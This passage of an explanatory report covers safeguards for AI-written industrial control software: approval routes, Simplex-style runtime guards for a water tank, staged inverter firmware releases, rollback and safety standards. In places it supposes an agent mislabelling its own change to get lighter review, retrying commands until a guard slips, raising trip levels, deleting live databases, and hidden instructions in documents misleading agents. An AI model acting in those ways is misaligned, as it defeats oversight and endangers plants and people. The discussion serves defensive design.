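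Neither Tu and colleagues nor Kersting and Benndorf report testing their systems against malicious documents, so the risk in PLC engineering remains unmeasured. Milder failures show that AI tools can be misled by what they read. Yang, He and colleagues found cases where AI reviewers trusted misleading descriptions or comments. Amazon says that in one of its retail incidents, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an internal wiki, which was outdated but had not been tampered with.

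KUKA's developers run their models on the company's own computers, which keeps customers' data inside the company but doesn't stop hidden instructions in documents that engineers bring in. Filters for suspicious text may help, although an attacker can rephrase the instructions. A more dependable defence is to assume that a document will sometimes mislead the agent and to limit the consequences. One system could extract only named values with units, an engineer could confirm those that affect a hazard, and a fixed rule could reject any alarm level above 198 cm.

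### Approval routes by consequence

Reviewing every change with the same care would exhaust the people whose judgement matters most. The approval routes below are a synthesis of the evidence above, not taken from any single study or standard, and they haven't been tested as a set.

| Change | Example | Who or what approves it | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort setpoint within fixed limits | An office moves from 21 to 22 °C | A program | The value is in range, and the limits are beyond the agent's reach |
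| Logic that affects comfort or efficiency | A new start time for ventilation | A program, plus one engineer who samples changes | Tests and a building simulation |
| Process control with separate protection | The tank's valve timing | A program and an engineer who knows the plant | Hazards, trace, and old and new versions in simulation |
| Software for many devices | Inverter firmware | A program and two people from different teams | The same, plus tests on real devices, a signed build and provenance |
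| Protection function | The tank's overflow trip, or a relay that clears faults on a power line | People independent of the author, with no automatic route | The full safety process, with AI output treated as a suggestion |

For changes in the first row, human approval of each one would add little. Hundreds of harmless requests a week would train people to click "accept", and they might do the same when a request involves the tank. Automatic decisions with hard limits, openly described as automatic, are safer than human approval that everyone knows is a formality.

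The agent must not choose the approval route for its own changes, because it might describe a new valve delay as "signal smoothing" and assign it to the second row. A conventional program can instead trace which outputs the edited lines can affect, and send anything it cannot classify to a stricter route. Changes to the tests, gate rules and limits should follow the route used for the most dangerous equipment they protect.

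Small changes can also add up. If an agent raises a room's temperature setpoint by half a degree every day, each change can be within the limit while the room becomes unbearable, so the limit has to apply to the total change. If the same agent starts the heating in a thousand buildings at six in the morning, a change meant for comfort puts a sudden load on the grid, so it should go through the approval process for software that affects many devices.

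## How can equipment stay safe when its new software is faulty?

Some faulty programs will pass every test, proof and approval. A runtime guard is a simple, separate mechanism that overrides the main controller before the equipment crosses a safety limit. The tank's separate level switch and shut-off valve are one example. They work the same way no matter who wrote the main program. But a guard has to act early enough, and some equipment has no safe way to stop.

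### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design for such a guard, the Simplex architecture, began as a way to change working software without risking the plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. It required only a small software edit, but the technician who wrote the several hundred lines of ladder logic had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped the whole process, so the line manager refused the improvement. An AI agent could write that edit in minutes, but the manager would still have reason to refuse it, because the change might stop the process again.

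A common protection against computer failures is to run copies of a program on several machines and take a majority vote, but this doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old version outvotes the new one and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system uses the faulty output. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

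Simplex uses two controllers and a decision module. The complex controller runs the plant in normal operation and performs well, but nobody has fully verified it. The safety controller only has to keep the plant safe, so it can be simple enough to verify. The decision module monitors the plant and hands control to the safety controller when necessary. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes an early demonstration in which a moving cart balanced an upright rod. Developers could load untested control programs while the cart was running, and the safety controller took over if the rod leaned too far.

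Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. The 777's normal flight software is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had already been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

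The two controllers don't have to give the same output, unlike the versions in N-version programming. Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* concludes, according to Foo's slides of the same name, that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity. The core can still share a mistake with the complex controller, for example if both use the wrong closing time for a valve, but engineers have far less code to search for it.

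### When the guard has to take over

A guard against faulty software has to act before the equipment reaches a limit. Crenshaw points out that a car 3 metres from a wall, moving towards it at 3 metres per second, will be unsafe within a second.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit. It calls a state recoverable if the safety controller could take over at that moment and keep the plant admissible from then on. The tank at 199 cm with its inlet fully open is admissible because no water has spilled, but it is not recoverable because no valve can close in time to prevent a spill.

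Let R be the set of recoverable states. In each scan, the plant is in some state x and the complex controller proposes a command u. Let F(x, u) be every state the plant could reach by the next scan, including under the worst permitted conditions. The switching rule is:

- if all of F(x, u) lies inside R, carry out u;
- otherwise, carry out the safety controller's command.

If the plant starts in R, it stays there on every scan, because each accepted command leaves it in R and the safety controller also keeps it there. This holds however the complex controller behaves, even if that controller is an AI system's first draft.

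Under Sha's rule, the decision module rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without checking whether they are correct. A bad program can therefore leave the tank empty all day without the module intervening.

Calculating F and R exactly can be too slow for a small controller. A common shortcut is to shrink R by the furthest the plant can move in one time step and switch as soon as the plant leaves this smaller set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that conditions calculated in advance take little computation at runtime but become overcautious if the safety estimate they are based on is too restrictive. Other designs check proposed commands during operation and use a stored safe plan if the check runs out of time.

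### The tank's trip level

Suppose the tank's guard scans every 0.1 seconds, like the main controller, and its shut-off valve also takes 3 seconds to close. Its limit is then the same as the main program's, 200 − 6.2 = 193.8 cm. Closing the valve at 194 cm would still keep the water from rising above 200 cm, but the guard's limit has to be 0.2 cm lower because the water can rise that much before the next scan.

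The table assumes full flow until a valve has shut.

| Main program | Highest level without the guard | Highest level with the guard at 193.8 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Orders closure at 190 cm | 196.2 cm | 196.2 cm |
| Orders closure at 195 cm | 201.2 cm, overflow | 200.0 cm |
| Orders closure at 190 cm after a two-second delay | 200.2 cm, overflow | 200.0 cm |
| Freezes with the inlet open | Overflow | 200.0 cm |

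All three faulty programs reach the same peak with the guard, because the peak depends only on the guard's timing. That peak is exactly at the rim, so a real site would set the trip level lower.

Other errors lower the limit further. If the sensor may read *e* cm too low, the water rises at *r* cm per second, a scan takes *s* seconds and the valve takes *t* seconds, the highest permissible trip level is

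200 − e − r(s + t).

A sensor that reads 1 cm low lowers the limit to 192.8 cm. A valve that takes 4 seconds lowers it to 191.8 cm, and both together lower it to 190.8 cm.

A low trip level can interfere with normal operation. If the flow falls steadily while the ordinary valve closes, the level rises about 3 cm instead of 6, and it peaks at about 193.2 cm when a correct program orders closure at 190 cm. A ripple could then set off a trip at 193.8 cm, only 0.6 cm higher. A trip at 190.8 cm would act on almost every fill. To prevent this, the site could lower the ordinary closing level to about 184 cm, which would lose 6 cm of storage.

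British guidance drawn up after the Buncefield fire, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, uses the same calculation to set the trip level for an actual tank. The tank is 20 metres high and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. If the flow takes two minutes to stop after the trip, another 40 cubic metres enter and raise the level by 8 cm, so the trip is set at 19.92 metres. The guidance adds that surges and thermal expansion may call for a larger margin. It also places an alarm 20 cm below the trip, so that an operator can usually stop the transfer before the trip acts.

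### Guards in plants, grids, vehicles and buildings

Plants protect equipment from faulty control software with separate safety PLCs or hardwired trips, in which a switch cuts the power to a valve or motor without any software. Germinario and colleagues give an average of 24.5 years between failures for one Siemens safety PLC and 27.7 years for a comparable ordinary model. The safety model's extra complexity makes it fail slightly more often, but it detects nearly all its failures and can respond to them. A safety PLC's application program should use a restricted language with few operations and data types, which makes the program easier to check.

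Separate hardware also protects the safety mechanism from faults in the main software. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that moves the safety controller and decision module from the processor that runs the complex controller to a dedicated chip.

Protection relays guard equipment on the grid. If faulty inverter firmware drives too much current through a cable, a relay can open the breaker, whatever caused the current to rise. But modern relays run firmware too, and a bad update could disable them. Utilities therefore rely on slower backup relays elsewhere on the network, and they often install relays from two manufacturers on important lines.

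In a vehicle, a torque monitor calculates the most torque that the pedal position could justify and compares it with an estimate of what the motor is delivering. If the motor exceeds the limit for more than a moment, the monitor cuts power to the motor. A separate chip may also send test calculations to the main processor and disable the motor if the answers are late or wrong. Brake software usually turns off the anti-lock function when it detects a fault. The driver can still stop a car that has conventional hydraulic brakes by pressing the brake pedal, but a fully electronic brake needs a second electronic system as a backup.

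Buildings rely on simpler cut-outs. A freeze thermostat stops a fan and closes the outdoor air damper before cold air can burst a water coil. Smoke detectors in the ducts stop fans that could spread smoke, and pressure switches stop a fan before it damages the ductwork. Installers often wire these devices directly into the equipment's control circuit, so a new program in the building controller can't override them.

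### Guards around AI-generated controllers

Researchers now apply the same idea to controllers that nobody can fully verify because an AI system produces their commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex to limit what a learned controller may do, but does not claim to make the controller itself verifiable. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark, has an independent evaluator decide whether a language model's industrial advice is acceptable. According to the paper, the benchmark does not inherit the formal guarantees of a verified guard.

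Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when a guard's protection stops depending on the source of the commands. They first show how a reasonable-looking guard can fail. Suppose it tests each proposed command separately and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. An AI system whose first proposal fails can simply make another. If all its proposals are unsafe and the guard's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is

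1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40 after 10 attempts, and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92 after 50.

The AI system needs no intention to defeat the guard, because many such systems routinely retry after a rejection.

The guard can calculate, from the sensor readings alone, which commands are safe in every state the plant might be in, and accept only those. When the tank reads 194 cm, the guard accepts a command to close the valve but rejects a command to open it, no matter how many times the software sends it.

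Wan and colleagues prove that if this check is a fixed calculation, the chance of a safety violation during a run is at most Γ + η. Γ is the chance that the plant's true state ever falls outside the range estimated from the sensors, and η is the chance that the engineers' safety argument for the plant and its fallback fails. The bound stays the same if someone replaces the AI system halfway through the run, even with a hostile one. A worse system only makes the fallback take over more often.

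The proof holds only if every command to the equipment passes through the guard and nobody changes the guard or the fallback. It would no longer hold if, for example, a rule waived the guard's check whenever the AI system reported high confidence.

Poor sensors set a further limit. Let α be the chance that the guard allows a command in a state where it is unsafe, and β the chance that it refuses the same command in a state where it is safe. Let δ measure how well the sensors distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Wan and colleagues show that

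α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In the tank, the inlet can safely stay open at 193 cm but must close at 195 cm. If waves blur the readings so much that δ is 0.1, a guard that wrongly leaves the inlet open only 1% of the time at 195 cm must close it at least 89% of the time at 193 cm. The site then needs a better sensor or a lower operating level, because the inequality applies to any guard software. These are mathematical results from a draft paper, and Wan and colleagues did not try the guard on equipment.

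### Does it still matter who wrote the main code?

A site could let an AI agent rewrite the main control program every day and concentrate its checking on the guard, a separate safety function that intervenes when a sensor detects danger. The guard's code is short and rarely changes, so it suits formal proof. This approach largely works for preventing a tank from overflowing. But a guard covers only dangers that someone anticipated and that a sensor can detect. For example, a guard against overflow would not stop a faulty program from running the pump dry.

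Guards also fail sometimes, so the quality of the main code affects how often accidents happen. Suppose the trip that keeps a tank from overflowing fails one time in 100 when needed. If the main program needs the trip once every ten years, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If faulty edits mean the trip is needed once a year, the tank overflows about once in 100 years. Code as unreliable as the AI-written programs for PLCWorld's hard tasks could mean the trip is needed much more often.

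The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot shows how a safety device can be out of action without anyone knowing. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' official account, a tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. while petrol was still flowing in. Three alarms depended on that gauge, so none of them sounded, and control room staff were used to relying on alarms. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the installers apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. Petrol began to spill by 5:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 6:00, injuring more than 40 people.

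#### Equipment with no safe state

Closing a valve makes the tank safe, but no single action does the same for a car at speed. Cutting the motor's power can end unwanted acceleration, but shutting down the steering or brakes could cause a crash. The fallback therefore has to keep controlling the car until it stops. This requires working sensors, power and actuators, which makes the fallback harder to keep simple.

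Some moving equipment has a simple fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

Disconnecting a hospital's electricity supply may protect the cables but could kill a patient on a ventilator. The safe response is to isolate the fault and run the ventilator from batteries and a generator, so a guard against faulty software has to start equipment as well as stop it. If the software that switches to backup power is faulty too, there may be no simpler system to fall back on.

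#### Guards that staff switch off

A guard that stops production needlessly gives staff a motive to bypass it. Suppose a tank fills 50 times a day and its guard trips falsely on 1% of fills, or about 180 times a year. If a real danger arises once a year, an operator who assumes that every trip is false will almost always be right.

AI-written code can cause more safety trips if it runs the plant closer to its limits to save time or energy. Sites should record each trip and investigate frequent trips as possible signs of a fault in the main program. A maintenance bypass of the safety system should expire automatically, so that nobody has to remember to remove it.

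#### Guards that trip together

Guards that each protect their own device correctly can together harm a larger system. In August 2016, a wildfire in California caused faults on power lines, and many solar inverters misread the brief disturbance as a dangerous drop in frequency. The grid lost almost 1,200 megawatts of solar power within moments, mostly because these inverters disconnected. A bad firmware update could similarly push thousands of inverters past their limits at once.

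Operators therefore have to test the guards' thresholds on a model of the whole grid, including what happens when many devices disconnect and reconnect together. Wan and colleagues' proof covers only a single guard, so it doesn't solve this problem, and extending it to several guards on separate channels would take new work.

#### Access to both programs

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The guarantee no longer holds if someone can alter the safety controller or the decision module. In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached an engineering computer that could reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They tried to install malicious code, but some controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led investigators to the attack.

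An AI agent on a computer with the same access could weaken both layers without hostile intent. If asked to stop nuisance trips, it might raise the main program's threshold and also raise the tank's trip level from 193.8 to 196 cm. Engineering software is also becoming more open to generated safety code. Germinario and colleagues report that Siemens's TIA Portal now accepts safety programs from outside tools if the programs use restricted graphical languages. This helps tools with fixed translation rules, like the one at CERN, but the format doesn't show whether a rule-based tool or a language model wrote the program.

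Rockwell's ban on AI edits to safety code is a sensible default, but it covers only Rockwell's own assistant. A site can also program the safety controller from a separate computer that the agent can't reach. Many safety controllers have a physical key switch that blocks new programs, but it works only if staff lock it again after maintenance. A float switch wired directly to the shut-off valve can protect against a single hazard, such as the tank overflowing, without a program that the agent could edit.

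## How should a change be released and reversed when the equipment is physical?

A runtime guard can contain one faulty device, but an operator who updates every device at once can spread the same fault to thousands of them. Staged release limits the harm by installing an update on a few devices first and on more only if those work well. If they don't, rollback returns them to the previous version. Web companies do both routinely, but both are harder with physical equipment. Staged release can miss faults that appear only in certain weather or when many devices act together, and rollback restores the old program to a plant that has changed since the update.

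### Stages, waiting times and stop rules

Suppose a manufacturer has new firmware for 600,000 home solar inverters. Its release plan might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Stage | Inverters with the new version | Minimum wait | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test bench | Two of each model, on a simulated grid | 1 week | Any test fails |
| One site | 20, with staff on hand | 1 week | Any inverter disconnects without explanation |
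| 1% | 6,000 | 2 weeks | More than 6 lose contact in a day |
| 10% | 60,000 | 2 weeks | More than 35 lose contact in a day |
| 50% | 300,000 | 1 week | More than 130 lose contact in a day |
| All | 600,000 | | |

Bench testing catches faults that affect every device. The single site adds real wiring and weather, and someone there can switch the inverters off by hand. Finding rarer faults requires a larger group. If a fault affects one inverter in 2,000, a site with 20 inverters has a 1% chance of including an affected one, while a group of 6,000 has a 95% chance.

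The manufacturer should fix the stop rules before the release, because afterwards the people who want it to continue will find it easy to explain failures away. The rules also have to allow for ordinary failures. Suppose an average of two in every 6,000 inverters lose contact each day, independently of each other. If the release stops whenever more than three lose contact in a day, chance alone would stop it about one day in seven. If the limit is six, the chance of a false stop over the whole two weeks is about 6%. Random variation is proportionally smaller in larger groups, so their limits can be closer to the normal rate. The manufacturer can also monitor an equal number of inverters still running the old version. If a thunderstorm disconnects as many of those, the update is probably not the cause.

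How long to wait before widening a release depends on how often the conditions for a fault arise. Few solar inverter faults show up at night, and the tank's two-second timer causes an overflow only at full flow. It can therefore make sense to count events as well as days, and to widen the release only after, say, 20 voltage dips or 50 fills at full flow.

### How much power each stage puts at risk

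If all 600,000 inverters produce 5 kW and disconnect together, the grid loses

600,000 × 5 kW = 3,000,000 kW = 3,000 MW.

Grid operators in continental Europe have long sized their fastest reserves for a loss of this size. The *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning* from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, sets these reserves at 3,000 MW in either direction to cover a "reference incident", a sudden loss of that much supply or demand. The reserves typically act within 30 seconds and stop the frequency from drifting further.

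ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019), as amended in December 2025, replaces the old rule with a method based on probability. *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025), published by Italy's energy regulator, ARERA, describes the calculation. It starts at the old figure of 3,000 MW, which is now a minimum, then simulates at least 200 years of operation and adds 100 MW at a time until critical conditions occur no more than once in 20 years.

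A first stage of 1% puts 30 MW at risk, which the grid can easily absorb. A stage of 50% puts 1,500 MW at risk, and the grid's reserves also have to cover any power station that fails that day. The manufacturer should therefore agree the size of the later stages with the grid operator. It should also spread each stage over many areas, because losing 30 MW in a single town could still disturb the local network.

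### Faults that appear only when many devices act together

Releasing a change in small stages protects the grid because each stage has little effect on it, but small stages therefore can't reveal a fault that appears only when the effect is large. ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 200 millihertz (mHz) as the largest lasting deviation allowed from the grid's normal 50 Hz. We assume that a 3,000 MW imbalance shifts the frequency by the full 200 mHz, and that smaller imbalances shift it in proportion.

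| Share of inverters updated | Power that changes at once | Frequency shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 MW | 2 mHz |
| 10% | 300 MW | 20 mHz |
| 50% | 1,500 MW | 100 mHz |
| 100% | 3,000 MW | 200 mHz |

Suppose that under the new firmware, inverters that disconnect in a disturbance all reconnect exactly 15 minutes later. By then other power stations have replaced their output, so their return creates a surplus that raises the frequency. The firmware also disconnects an inverter if the frequency is more than 150 mHz above nominal. In the first three rows, the inverters reconnect and stay on. In the last row, they raise the frequency past that limit, disconnect again, and repeat the cycle 15 minutes later.

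Every stage up to 50% would pass. Smaller steps after that would help little, because the fault first appears at about 75%, when 2,250 MW is already involved. The manufacturer has to find the fault by simulating the whole fleet, and can prevent it by giving each inverter a random reconnection delay. The manufacturer can also update every inverter on one small local network, which would reveal local voltage problems but not problems with the frequency of the whole grid.

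The simulation has to match the installed devices. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth* (2026) describes a 2022 disturbance near Odessa, Texas, in which a power line fault led solar inverters producing about 1.7 GW to disconnect within seconds. Investigators traced this to default protection settings that might suit small installations. Common grid models did not capture protection built into the inverters, and installed settings did not always match the modelled ones. Demand can disconnect in the same way, as it did in Virginia in 2024, when lightning disturbed the voltage on a line and about 60 data centres switched to backup power, taking around 1.5 GW of demand off the grid.

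Hawaii had a similar problem with its rooftop solar panels and solved it by changing inverter settings remotely. Older standards required inverters to shut down at the first sign of abnormal voltage or frequency. This is reasonable for one house, but if most of the solar power in an area shuts down together, the original disturbance gets worse. Hawaiian Electric and the manufacturer Enphase therefore agreed on settings that keep inverters connected through a wider range of disturbances, and for longer. In early 2015 they announced that they had updated about 800,000 inverters. IEEE Spectrum's *In one day 800000 microinverters remotely retrofitted on Oahu* reports that the work took a single day. Enphase Energy's *Enphase's software-defined microinverters and remote upgrade capability* puts the savings from avoided site visits at tens of millions of dollars.

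None of these accounts mentions releasing the update in stages. A wrong setting could have had serious effects, because the inverters could supply up to 140 MW, compared with 180 MW for the state's largest fossil-fuel plant according to Greentech Media's *Can Microinverters Stabilize Hawaii’s Shaky Grid?* The companies did reduce the risk in other ways, by working out the settings with the utility beforehand, sending new parameters instead of new logic, and using a link that contacted every inverter every five minutes. The remote update succeeded, but the announcement came too early to show how the new settings performed in later disturbances.

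### CrowdStrike's staged program and unstaged file

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors Windows computers and regularly receives small files describing new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then the file had reached computers around the world, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million of them were restarting repeatedly.

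CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of file whose definition listed 21 inputs, when the program supplied only 20. The tests and the first few files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the program never needed the missing value. One of the July files was the first to require specific content there, so the program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed the computer.

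An automatic validator had approved the file because the validator relied on the definition, which listed 21 inputs, and did not run the file in the program. The check contained the same wrong assumption as the file, as happened with the misread X22 signal in PLCWorld.

CrowdStrike did release new versions of the program in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone. The version with the miscount went through this process in February without the fault appearing, because no file yet used the 21st input. Four files of the new type also worked normally in the following months. Releasing the July file in stages could have exposed the fault on a small group of computers, but CrowdStrike treated such files as configuration data and did not stage their release. It now releases them to a small group first and then to successively wider ones, waits at each step,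 and rolls back the release if problems appear.

Operators of control software could easily make the same distinction between code and settings. But settings that affect the equipment should go through the same stages as code, because a wrong closing level in a settings file can make the tank overflow just as faulty code can.

CrowdStrike doesn't attribute the fault to AI. It says its detection engineers write the matching rules in these files, and that the files are separate from the AI models in its product.

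### Two copies of the firmware

CrowdStrike's program starts early when a computer boots, so a computer with the faulty file could crash again before it had time to fetch the corrected one. Many embedded devices avoid this kind of trap by reserving two areas of memory, called partitions, for firmware. An update then works as follows:

1. The device keeps running the old version from partition A while it downloads the new one into partition B.
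2. It checks the signature and hash of the complete file. If the power fails during the download, version A is still intact.
3. It records that it should try B once, and restarts at a moment when the equipment can do without it.
4. The boot loader, a small program that runs first, starts B along with a watchdog, a hardware timer that resets the device unless the software keeps signalling that it is running.
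5. The new version runs health checks. For example, it confirms that it can read its sensors, finish each scan on time and reach the control centre.
6. If the checks pass, the device makes B its permanent version. If B freezes or fails a check, the device resets and the boot loader returns to A.

This works well for firmware that won't start, though some cheap devices lack the memory for a second copy, and the boot loader often has no spare copy. It is less useful against faults that appear later. A tank controller with the two-second timer would start normally, read the level and finish its scans on time, so it would make the faulty version permanent.

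An October 2025 update to Jeep's Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids shows how a fault can appear in use. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which the manufacturer filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, the update could disrupt communication between the telematics unit, which connects the car to outside networks, and the computer that controls the hybrid drive. That computer could then reset while the car was moving and cut power without warning. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles. A health check in a parked car might have missed this, and a reviewer might reasonably have assumed that the faulty software, which belonged to the telematics unit, could not affect driving.

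Electrek dates the update to 10 October and reports that some cars had to be towed. The manufacturer's records of possible cases also begin that day, but it didn't open an investigation until 14 October, the day the regulator called to say it had received more than 200 complaints. The recall report mentions no known accidents or injuries, doesn't attribute the fault to AI, and doesn't say whether the release had stages. A rule that stopped the release after a handful of reports of lost power might have saved several days.

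The manufacturer first changed a policy on its own servers to prevent further losses of power, rather than reinstalling the old version. WardsAuto reports that engineers were still developing a permanent fix. A change elsewhere in the system can sometimes remove the trigger for a fault faster than new software can reach every device.

### Why going back is harder than in a web service

A web company can keep its old servers running during an update and send users back to them within seconds. A plant usually has only one tank, so the old program has to take over the tank in whatever state the new one left it. Suppose a new program fails just after adding acid to a mixing vessel. If the old program restarts from its first step, it will add the acid again. A restart can also erase the program's record of whether a tank was filling or draining. Engineers therefore have to decide beforehand which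 states a rollback may start from and how to bring the plant to one of them.

Stored data can also make a rollback unsafe. Suppose the new version of the tank program records the closing level in millimetres, as 1900, while the old version uses centimetres. After a rollback, the old program reads the setting as 1900 cm and never closes the valve. Engineers tested and approved the old program, but with settings in centimetres. The device should keep a copy of the old settings with the old firmware and restore both together.

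A failed device may also have lost the connection it needs to receive a repair. At ten homes a day, one technician would need 600 working days to reach 6,000 inverters and 60,000 to reach 600,000. Recovery was slow even for CrowdStrike's customers, who had people near most of their computers. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that just over 97% of Windows installations of the company's software were back online after five days and about 99% after ten.

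Some devices store the lowest firmware version number they will accept and reject anything older. This protects against an attacker deliberately installing old firmware with a known security hole, which the device might otherwise accept because it still carries the manufacturer's valid signature. If the device raises the minimum as soon as it installs an update, the operator can't return to the previous version. If it waits until the update has been shown to work, the operator can still roll back, but an attacker can also still install the old version. A reasonable compromise is to raise the minimum at the end of the waiting time, after the health checks and the stage's stop rules have had a chance to work.

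A rollback is also a release, and it can be dangerous too. If the manufacturer sends all 600,000 inverters back to the old version at midday, they restart together and the grid loses 3,000 MW, which is the loss the staged release was meant to prevent. Restarting 6,000 at a time, with five minutes for each group, takes a little over eight hours. Solar inverters without batteries produce nothing at night, so they could all restart at once then, but only if the rollback can be safely delayed until dark.

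Finally, rolling back the software does not repair any damage the change caused to the equipment, so someone may have to inspect the equipment before it restarts. The rollback plan should specify who is responsible for that inspection.

### More releases, and agents that watch their own changes

The release plan for the inverters takes seven weeks, but an AI agent could write a new version every week, or every day. If each version must be tested on the same 6,000 inverters for two weeks, the manufacturer can release at most 26 versions a year. Separate test groups would allow more, but several versions would then be in use at once, and engineers would have to work out which one had caused a problem. Combining many edits in one release would also make the cause of a failure harder to find.

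The easiest way to release more changes is to shorten the wait at each stage, and a series of successful releases will make this look safe. Cutting the 1% stage from two weeks to two days would hardly affect how many crashes are caught, because crashes usually show up quickly. But it could let through faults that appear only during a heatwave or a rare voltage dip. A site that wants to shorten a wait should first list the conditions that the shorter period would leave out, and test the change under those conditions in simulation.

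If operators also ask the agent that wrote a change to watch its release, the agent is again checking its own work. It has information about what the change was meant to do, but it could repeat its original mistake or dismiss early failures as noise. AI agents have deleted live databases, which shows how quickly an agent with broad permissions can act on a wrong conclusion.

The agent could still be allowed to pause a release, because an unnecessary pause usually causes only a delay. A separate program should decide whether to widen the release, using stop rules and measurements that the agent cannot edit. Some of those measurements should come from outside the updated devices, because faulty inverter firmware might report normal output while a meter at the local substation shows a drop in power. The agent should not be able to order a rollback alone, because a rollback could make thousands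 of inverters restart together.

AI monitoring could also make releases safer. In the Jeep case, regulators in the United States and Canada had both noticed discussion of the fault in online forums by the fourth day. A monitoring system that analyzed complaints, dealers' reports and vehicle data together might have connected them sooner. As with code review, the monitoring system would ideally be different from the one that wrote the update.

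### Security patches that cannot wait

A slow release leaves most devices unprotected while attackers may already be studying the fix to learn what it repairs. CrowdStrike built its rapid file updates so that customers could respond quickly to new attack techniques. Whether to wait depends on which risk is larger. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault that a ten-day staged release would reveal, and that the fault would do about as much harm as a successful attack. If the chance of a damaging attack on unpatched devices is 0.1% per day, waiting adds a risk of about 1%, so the staged release is worth it. If attackers are already using the weakness and the daily chance is 1%, waiting adds almost 10%, and a faster release is better. Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but people who estimate them at least have to compare the two dangers.

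Even an urgent patch can go to a small group of machines first for a short time. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed a computer the next time Windows sent a certain kind of notification, so an hour on a few computers would probably have exposed the fault. Faults in control software can take longer to appear, but the manufacturer can reduce the chance of one by releasing the security fix without the new features planned for the same release. During the staged release, an operator can often block the network path that an attack would use. Operators of plants whose controllers are cut off from outside networks can usually wait longer for a patch than owners of internet-connected home inverters.

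If an urgent security patch fails, returning to the old version is unsafe because attackers may know its weakness. Before releasing the patch, the manufacturer can build a third version that combines the old control logic with the security fix and has a higher version number, so that devices will accept it. Engineers need to test this version too, since even a small security fix can change how long the controller's scan takes.

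## What do safety standards and laws require of AI-written control software?

Most safety standards and laws apply equally to control software written by people and by AI systems. For a safety function, engineers can either show that the AI system is a trustworthy tool or check everything it produces. Current language models are hard to justify as trustworthy tools, and checking all their output takes away much of the time they save. The laws mainly cover who may change software, how manufacturers keep it secure and who is liable for harm. They contain much less about whether the control logic is correct.

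### A tool to trust or an author to check

LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety*, a white paper from a company that sells testing tools, describes tool qualification as a way to keep the risk from tool errors acceptably low, either because the errors are few or because they cannot affect safety. For example, engineers trust a well-proven compiler because it makes few errors, and they accept a colleague's code because reviews and tests should catch its errors before the code runs a plant.

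IEC 61508 divides software tools into three classes, which EL-Sayed (2024) explains in *IEC 61508*, a set of slides for the certification company UL Solutions. The last column below applies his definitions to AI systems.

| Class | What an error in the tool can do | Conventional example | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the executable code | Text editor | An assistant that explains existing code |
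| T2 | Hide a defect, but not create one | Static analyser | A model that reviews code or writes tests |
| T3 | Put a defect into the executable code | Optimising compiler | A model that writes or edits the program |

One AI agent can act as a tool of all three classes within a few minutes. Computer&AUTOMATION's *AI Tool for Safety Engineering* describes Transforma, an extension to a PLC programming environment. Transforma is a T3 tool because it turns safety requirements into Structured Text, and also a T2 tool because it generates test cases.

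IEC 61508 requires evidence that a T3 tool does what its specification or documentation states. The evidence can come from a long record of use or from validation tests. Without it, engineers need effective measures against faults the tool might introduce, so the standard can allow an untrusted tool if its output is well checked.

EL-Sayed criticises the standard for requiring no risk analysis of T1 tools, which include tools for managing requirements. An AI system that drafts the specification might therefore need no risk analysis, even though inadequate specification was the most common cause of incidents in HSE's analysis. A strict assessor could argue that a drafted requirement contributes indirectly to the code, which would make the AI system a T3 tool.

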